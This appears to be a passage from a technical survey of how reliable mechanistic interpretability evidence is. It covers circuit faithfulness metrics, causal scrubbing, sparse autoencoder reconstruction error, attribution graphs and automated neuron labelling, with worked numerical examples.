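The model got worse, as expected, but the circuit hardly did, and on the hardest sentences it favored the right name by more than twice the model's margin. The circuit did well because the test removes information that would have made it do worse. To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate every route outside it. The original circuit includes only one route into the heads that detect repetition, from the second "John", because no other route had mattered in the original sentences. In the full model, the repeated "Mary" also reaches those heads, and one S-inhibition head then divides its attention between the two names. In the isolated circuit, the ablation blocks that second route, so the heads can suppress only "John".

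When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two sets of sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections. The connections overlapped by 92% for the first set and 85% for the second. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair about which heads the model uses. But the original circuit did not reproduce the model's behaviour on either set, and the three-step algorithm doesn't describe what the model does there.

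### Choices behind a faithfulness score

If ablation can make a circuit look better than the model, it matters how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They differed in whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, what value they substituted, and whether they did so at every word or only at some.

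Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matches the original claim. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues patched in activations from another sentence instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word. They remark that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues far less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to a different one.

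The percentage also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.95 ÷ 2.05, or 95%. Dividing first gives 87.5% and 400%, which average about 244%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives substantially higher figures for their circuit too.

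Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think such extremes are mostly harmless. They usually occur where the model's own preference is close to zero, so dividing by it makes a tiny gap between circuit and model huge, as with the 0.1 above. This explains the most extreme scores but doesn't show that the circuit matches the model on every ordinary sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

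Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer whose true algorithm is known because researchers compiled its weights from a program. The transformer computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero removes the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it doesn't count under the second test.

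Both answers are correct, and the same choice arises for the IOI circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit has to contain everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. With mean ablation, it only has to contain what the model uses to choose between the names. Which circuit is best therefore depends on the set of prompts, the metric and the ablation method.

### Causal scrubbing

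Causal scrubbing leaves fewer of these choices to the experimenter, because the explanation itself determines what to replace. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced it in 2022. It has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries.
2. Replace the activation of each part that supposedly matters with its activation on another input that agrees on that information. Replace everything else with activations from random inputs.
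3. Measure how much of the network's performance survives.

Suppose all four input pairs to the "either" network are equally likely, and the hypothesis is that A alone determines the output by carrying the first input. We may replace A's activation only with one from an input pair that has the same first value, which changes nothing. Under this hypothesis, B is irrelevant, so we give it a random value. The output is still always right when the first input is 1, but when the first input is 0, the output follows B's random value and is right half the time. Overall, 75% of the outputs are right.

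For comparison, the intact network is right 100% of the time, and a network with random values for both A and B is right 62.5% of the time. The share of performance recovered is

$$\frac{75 - 62.5}{100 - 62.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The hypothesis fails because B matters. If we add that B carries the second input, we can replace B only with its value from a run with the same second input, and recovery rises to 100%.

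When a hypothesis fails a resampling test, something it treated as irrelevant does affect the behaviour on the tested inputs, but the failure doesn't show which of its claims is wrong. The hypothesis might describe the main mechanism correctly and fail only because of a few small omissions. Resampling can also combine activations that never occur together in ordinary use, and the network may handle these combinations badly for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

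A pass means that the information the hypothesis leaves out was not needed, on average, for these inputs. A pass is more informative when the hypothesis leaves out more. The hypothesis that every part matters and carries the whole input always passes, because it permits no replacements. A false claim of irrelevance can also pass. In the version of the network where D and E cancel, the hypothesis that neither has any effect passes if we replace both with their values from the same random input, because they still cancel. It fails if we take the values from different inputs, because they often don't cancel.

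Causal scrubbing also requires a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues, who left this kind of test out of their own experiments, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% doesn't tell anyone whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote down three properties of an ideal circuit and built a statistical test for each:

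- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit and assume to be useless.

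They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them from transformers with weights compiled from a program. Each of the other four performs a different task: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), filling in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function (docstring), choosing a later year for the end of a war (greater-than), and choosing the name in the IOI task.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
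|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed everything are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers.

Wang and colleagues reported that every head in the IOI circuit passes their minimality criterion. Shi and colleagues later found that they could delete about 20% of that circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing a head, so removing a backup head could have an effect, while Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit.

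Only a perfect circuit would pass the strict tests, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so both are clearly far from arbitrary, though they are not exact. The damage caused by removing a circuit was a poor measure of its quality. When the researchers substituted activations from altered prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit.

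Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests assume that the circuit has the property unless there is enough evidence against it. A circuit that lacks the property can therefore pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Searching creates another statistical problem, because the best of many candidate sets of heads will look good partly by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure with the labels exchanged within pairs of examples to measure how large an effect the search finds by chance. Other researchers run the same search on an untrained network. A larger effect than chance would produce is unusual, but as the 2026 paper notes, it does not show that the set is minimal, unique or correctly interpreted.

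### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

Algorithms now find most circuits, and they don't always return the same one. A common measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), the average index ranged from 0.64 for the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.89 for the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

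Part of the variation comes from the search method. Removing every connection in turn is slow, so the leading method estimates each connection's importance while changing the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. At each step, it measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the connection's activation. It then multiplies the average response by the total change in activation. A newer method by Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead weights each response by how much the activation changed in that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the responses are 10 and 2. The leading method scores the connection at 6. The newer method scores it at 2, because the activation did not change during the step with the high response. On four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the newer method's circuits agreed with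 one another at least as well as the leading method's, and often better.

Better scoring did not remove the differences between phrasings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied how GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, and found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Models trained to have few connections also used different circuits for different templates.

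They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This does not quite follow, since endless phrasings could still fall into a few groups, as these templates did. But nobody has a principled way to tell in advance which group a new phrasing belongs to, so a circuit found using one set of templates is weak evidence about how the model handles another.

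Nainani and colleagues had found that the model used the same heads on all their sentences, which seems to suggest the opposite. Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. In the IOI task, they found that circuits for single prompts form distinct clusters, and that heads receive different signals in different clusters. Across four languages, the model reused its components but often sent language-specific signals between them. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads even when those heads receive different information.

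Other recent results also depend on what researchers count:

- *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated a search five times in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. Of the 180 attention heads that turned up in any run, 149 appeared in at least four. Only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did.
- *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two samples of examples for Gemma-2-2B and found an overlap in connections of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. The researchers average the features in each circuit into a vector for steering the model, and these vectors were nearly the same both times (with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).
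- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models tell living things from objects, reports an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs with different random seeds and examples.

It is therefore usually safer to claim that certain attention heads take part in a behaviour than to make claims about exact neurons or connections. The steering result also shows that an intervention can work reliably even when the circuit behind it partly depends on the sample. Stability is only limited evidence that a circuit is correct, because a method with a consistent bias would return the same wrong circuit every time.

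### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a model's activations, meaning one weighted sum of them, and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds such directions. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that a direction can pass this test even though the model does not use it, because patching it can activate a dormant pathway.

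A network with three neurons shows how. P and R both copy the input $x$, and Q always outputs 0. The network outputs $2Q + R$, so P has no effect, Q could have an effect but never does, and R does all the work. Now patch only the sum $P + Q$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, keeping the difference $P - Q$ as it was:

| Run | P | Q | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
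| Source, $x = 5$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with $P + Q$ from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to exactly what it would be if the patch had replaced $x$, and the same happens for any two inputs. P supplies the information about $x$, and the patch pushes it into Q, a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. This can make it look as though the network stores $x$ in $P + Q$, which it does not. Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in language models, including in the MLPs of GPT-2 small during the IOI task. When they patched only the part of the direction that later layers can read, most of the effect disappeared.

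In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, argued that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A check based on the definition would then reject explanations that both sides consider sound. They attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

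The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither denies that the patches change the output, and neither thinks subspace patching is useless. Makelov and colleagues present a successful case from the IOI task, where earlier work on the circuit indicated where to look, and the reply credits their examples with moving the field forward. Both sides also think the way researchers evaluate a direction affects whether its score is meaningful.

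Researchers still disagree about when a successful patch counts as an explanation. $P + Q$ works for every pair of inputs, so it is enough for someone who only wants to control the three-neuron network. But the network does not compute its output from $P + Q$, since ablating P changes nothing and Q is always 0. This is harder to judge in a language model, because a pathway that is dormant on the prompts in a study may be active on others. Patching would then have revealed a pathway that the model does use, but not for the behaviour the researchers were trying to explain.

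## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

A patching experiment shows what happens when researchers change one part of a model, but not how much of the model's activity they have ignored. They can measure that directly with a sparse autoencoder. They feed it a layer's activations, get back an approximation built from features, and subtract the approximation from the original. The remainder is the part of the activations that the features do not account for.

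### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that a layer holds for one token. A sparse autoencoder turns $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and then turns those strengths into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest, while others zero every strength below a threshold. The second formula multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ come from training, which typically minimises

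$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. $S(f)$ penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

For example, suppose $x$ is (3.1, 3.9), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each active feature adds 0.5 to the training loss. The first two features rebuild $x$ exactly, with a loss of 1. The third feature at strength 5 gives (3, 4), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1). The remainder's squared length adds 0.02, so the total loss is 0.52. Training therefore favours the inexact version. Researchers accept some remainder to keep the list of features short.

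*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight sparse autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. All of them used about 35 to 44 features per token. The largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest, and its average squared error was 58% lower (1.14, down from 2.72).

### Loss recovered

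The size of the remainder doesn't show how much it matters to the model. To find out, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the later layers run, and measure the model's loss. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average it over a large amount of text, and lower is better. They then compare the result with what happens when they ablate the layer's activations:

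$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the ablated model 9.0, and the model with reconstructed activations 3.3. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{9.0 - 3.3}{9.0 - 3.0} = \frac{5.7}{6.0} = 95\%$$

The 95% score is measured relative to a broken model, whose loss of 9.0 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Almost any working language model would score well by comparison, and one with a loss of 3.6 would score 90%. The score therefore doesn't show that the features capture 95% of what the layer does.

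A rise of 0.3 over the intact model's loss is considerable, because the right token then typically gets about 26% less probability ($e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$). Developers need a lot of extra computation to lower a model's loss by that much. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that when they passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation.

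The score also depends on the kind of ablation. If researchers replaced activations with their average instead of with zeros and the ablated loss was 6.0, the same reconstruction would score only 90%. Leask and colleagues measured scores of 91.5% against zeros and 87.6% against averages for the smallest dictionary, and 98.0% and 97.0% for the largest.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide damage that is concentrated in a few of them. In the invented example, the whole rise of 0.3 could come from 5% of the tokens. The loss on each of those would rise by 6, which makes the right token about 400 times less likely, while the other 95% of tokens would be unaffected. If the damaged tokens were the answers to sums, the model would have lost its ability to do arithmetic, and the score would still be 95%. Researchers can check for this by reporting the loss separately for different kinds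 of text.

Errors cluster in practice. The dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar. On text where that feature is active, squared error is higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 for the larger one.

### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

Gao and colleagues found that the error falls towards a level above zero as the dictionary grows. A big enough dictionary would eliminate the error if it came only from features that smaller dictionaries couldn't hold. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error in 329 sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

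They split the remainder into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activations $x$ and a part that it cannot. For example, if a dictionary has no feature for French, the remainder for French text will contain the direction that represents French, which a linear map can predict from $x$. A larger dictionary could learn the missing feature. Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the remainder, depending on the autoencoder.

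Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part nonlinear error. In the middle layers they examined, it instead stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. At other layers it shrank somewhat, but they had too few autoencoders of different sizes to be sure of the trend. Their forecast that nonlinear error will persist in still larger dictionaries depends on the pattern from the middle layers continuing.

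To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder really differ, the researchers trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and they come from the remainder of a single autoencoder. The nonlinear part does affect the model's performance, however. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

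A slower search for the best feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variation by only 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so error on a hard passage tends to persist as the dictionary grows.

This evidence covers only one tool, the sparse autoencoder. It can only add up fixed directions, so it may poorly represent anything the model stores in another form, such as the circular arrangement of weekdays found in some language models. Engels and colleagues could predict some of the nonlinear error from features of earlier components, which suggests that part of this error can be explained, but not by a single layer's dictionary.

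### Dictionaries that disagree

A dictionary could reconstruct a model's activations almost completely and still divide them in a way that has little to do with how the model computes. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical units", which they define as a set of features that is unique and complete and contains no feature that splits into simpler ones.

In one experiment, researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the two dictionaries overlapped, so the combination counted the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers compared the features' directions instead. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the dictionary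 half its size.

Most of the other features in larger dictionaries were finer versions of features in smaller ones, but some merged several features. Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have a feature for every combination, so a blue square takes only one active feature. The penalty for active features favours the second dictionary, even though the model keeps colour and shape apart.

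To look for such merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany and space, but also electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the decomposition explains only 55% of the variation in the directions. These results are good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but not that these parts are the true basic units.

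Which features a dictionary contains also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The shared fraction was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

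These percentages vary with the autoencoder's design and training. An older kind of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active features, was more consistent. Earlier studies found more than 90% of features shared in smaller dictionaries for GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

A feature that appears in only one run is not necessarily wrong. One dictionary may have "blue" and "square" where another has "blue square", and both can rebuild the same activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. But disagreement between runs undermines any claim that one dictionary lists *the* features of a model. Paulo and Belrose found that many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run probably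 misses some meaningful ones. This matters especially when searching for a particular feature, such as one for deception, because failing to find it is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

A list of features does not by itself explain how a model reaches its output. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

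The method starts from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features, instead of reconstructing a single list of activations as a sparse autoencoder does. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

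With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that the easiest tokens did not inflate the figure. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, where it had 30 million features.

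A replacement model that is wrong about half the time would be a poor basis for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure what the transcoder misses at every layer and token, and add that amount back. They also freeze the scaling factors that keep activations in range and the attention patterns, so that each position draws on the others as much as it did in the original run. The corrected version then reproduces the original activations and output exactly.

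The corrections would produce this perfect match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The graph shows the corrections as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace them back further. For example, if a feature receives 6 units of input from one feature, 2 from another and 2 from an error node, the graph accounts for 80% of its input.

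#### What one graph shows

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku contains one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. On the second pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Both pathways feed into the answer, 95.

The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. This fits the explanation, because the remaining 9 added to itself would give a last digit of 8. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The intervention confirms that these features affect the last digit, but the exact rule remains uncertain.

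The influence the graphs assigned between features generally predicted fairly well what happened when the researchers ablated the earlier feature (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order). The graphs were less reliable over longer distances. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects.

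#### What the graphs omit

Some omissions come from the error nodes. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace where they came from. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text, so one would expect it to do badly on such an unusual prompt.

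Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain how the attention patterns formed. When a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns.

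The graphs also leave out inactive features unless researchers add them by hand. This can matter when one feature suppresses another. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer, so explaining why the model invents an answer may depend on inactive features.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the full graphs because they are too large to read. On one prompt that calls for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting gave a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. This score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features, with more influential nodes given more weight. It is a different measure from Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The simplified diagrams in the published examples contain still less, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those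 diagrams explain.

In their companion study of Haiku, the Anthropic team report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and "satisfying" has no fixed threshold. The published case studies come from the successful attempts, so a new prompt may not give an equally clear graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published with the software two months later, claimed only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

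Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could misdescribe the model. For a prompt about capital cities, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but if the model does strengthen the signal step by step, the graph gets the mechanism wrong. Measuring reconstruction error would not reveal this mistake, because the predicted activations would still be correct.

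### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In 2026, several researchers returned to explaining models through their original neurons. If a short list of neurons is enough, researchers don't need to train a dictionary, and the remainder is the effect of the neurons that the explanation leaves out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features without being less faithful.

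This may be compatible with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues zeroed every neuron below a fixed activation, then compared neurons with transcoders on reconstruction error, number of active units and interpretability. Arora and colleagues compared the circuits that researchers can trace with each. Neurons can do well in the circuit comparison even if a fixed cutoff is a poor way to choose them.

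In November 2026, Curt Tigges of the interpretability company Goodfire and several co-authors released "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis". The measurements given here come only from a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026). According to that post, the Goodfire team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

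That percentage isn't comparable with loss recovered. If the original loss were 3.0, as in the invented example, it would rise to 3.087, and with an ablated loss of 9.0, the loss recovered would be 98.6%. The 7.8% also excludes the neurons of another expert, which runs on every token and which the team left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the share kept under the same rule was about 18%.

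The follow-up measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9% or less. That share fell as models grew in all four families of dense models, which use every MLP neuron on every token. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it must still keep about 20 times as many.

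| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases are hard to compare across families because the Gemma models span a hundredfold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold one. The results also deserve less weight than those of a paper with known authors and review history. The post is the writer's first on the forum, and nobody had commented on it. The Gemma figures are consistent with one another, which rules out a simple arithmetic error but doesn't confirm the measurements. All the models are open, so other researchers could repeat the measurements fairly easily.

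If the trend holds, the falling share means that larger models use their neurons more selectively. But how easily a person can read an explanation depends on the number of neurons, and 286,000 for one token is far too many to inspect by hand. The neurons kept also change from token to token, so even a short list for one token would not cover a whole task. Counting neurons does not show whether each one has a single meaning.

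### How small gaps add up

An explanation with many steps can be much less reliable than any of them. Suppose it has twenty steps, each of which is correct on 97% of inputs, and the explanation as a whole is correct only if every step is. If the errors are independent, the share of inputs on which it is correct is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Independence means that failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. If all 20 steps failed on the same 3% of inputs, the explanation would be correct on 97% of inputs. If each step failed on a different 3%, the explanation would be wrong on $20 \times 3\% = 60\%$ of inputs and correct on 40%. Given only the steps' individual scores, the explanation could therefore be correct on anywhere from 40% to 97% of inputs.

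Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Unusual inputs may be hard for every step, which makes the failures overlap and raises the overall score. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries do poorly on the same tokens, which suggests such overlap, although those dictionaries described the same layer, not successive steps. An early error can also cause later ones. In the uncorrected replacement model, a mistake in one layer gives the next layer an input unlike those its transcoder was trained on. Researchers who test each step with the original model's activations will not see this effect.

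Multiplying percentages is also wrong for some explanations. If two steps are alternative routes to the same answer, the explanation may still hold if one of them is wrong. A score such as 95% loss recovered is a ratio of average losses, not the share of inputs on which a step is correct, so raising it to the twentieth power would give a meaningless number.

Gaps accumulate along the paths of an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score along with the completeness score. It measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the words of the prompt without meeting an error node. On one prompt, the graphs from cross-layer and single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The single-layer graphs have longer paths, and each extra step is another chance to meet an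 error node. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the single-layer graph. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, which are close to the actual replacement scores. The match is partly luck, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

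Researchers can measure the combined effect of errors by running all the approximations together and comparing the result with the original model. The uncorrected replacement model's 50% agreement comes from such a test. That figure reflects errors that overlap, cancel or cause one another, but only on the prompts tested.

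## Descriptions in words of what a part does

In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", the features have descriptions such as "numbers ending in 6". Researchers calculate reconstruction error, loss recovered and replacement scores from the features' activations alone. These scores would stay the same if every description were wrong, so researchers need to test the descriptions separately.

### How a neuron or feature gets its label

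To label a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text or images, find the inputs that activate the neuron or feature most strongly, and write a phrase for what those inputs have in common. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) lists the study of single neurons among the field's early lines of work.

Even an old language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so language models now write most of the labels. Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI set out a way to do this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023):

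1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text, marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a phrase.
2. GPT-4 reads the phrase and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the phrase is "cats", and the neuron's activations on the words of "The black cat sat" are 0, 2, 9 and 1. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 based on the phrase have a correlation of 0.98 with these activations. On a second sentence, "The old dog sat", the activations are 0, 2, 6 and 0, but the predictions based on the phrase are all 0. The correlation over both sentences is 0.80, although the neuron and the phrase are the same as before.

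Labels that look alike can also make different predictions. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, lists two machine-written labels for one feature in GPT-2 small: "mentions of the word 'cat'" and "references to cats". The first label predicts that the feature will respond to `cat` as the name of a computer command but not to "kitten", and the second predicts the reverse. Both labels would fit a set of examples that all use the word "cat" for pet cats.

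Strong activations are usually rare, so a label based on them may describe only a small part of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron with the label "cats" is active on 1,000 words of a test collection, with these invented counts:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Words | Words about cats | Share about cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 60–80% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 40–60% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
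| Below 40% | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 229 | 23% |

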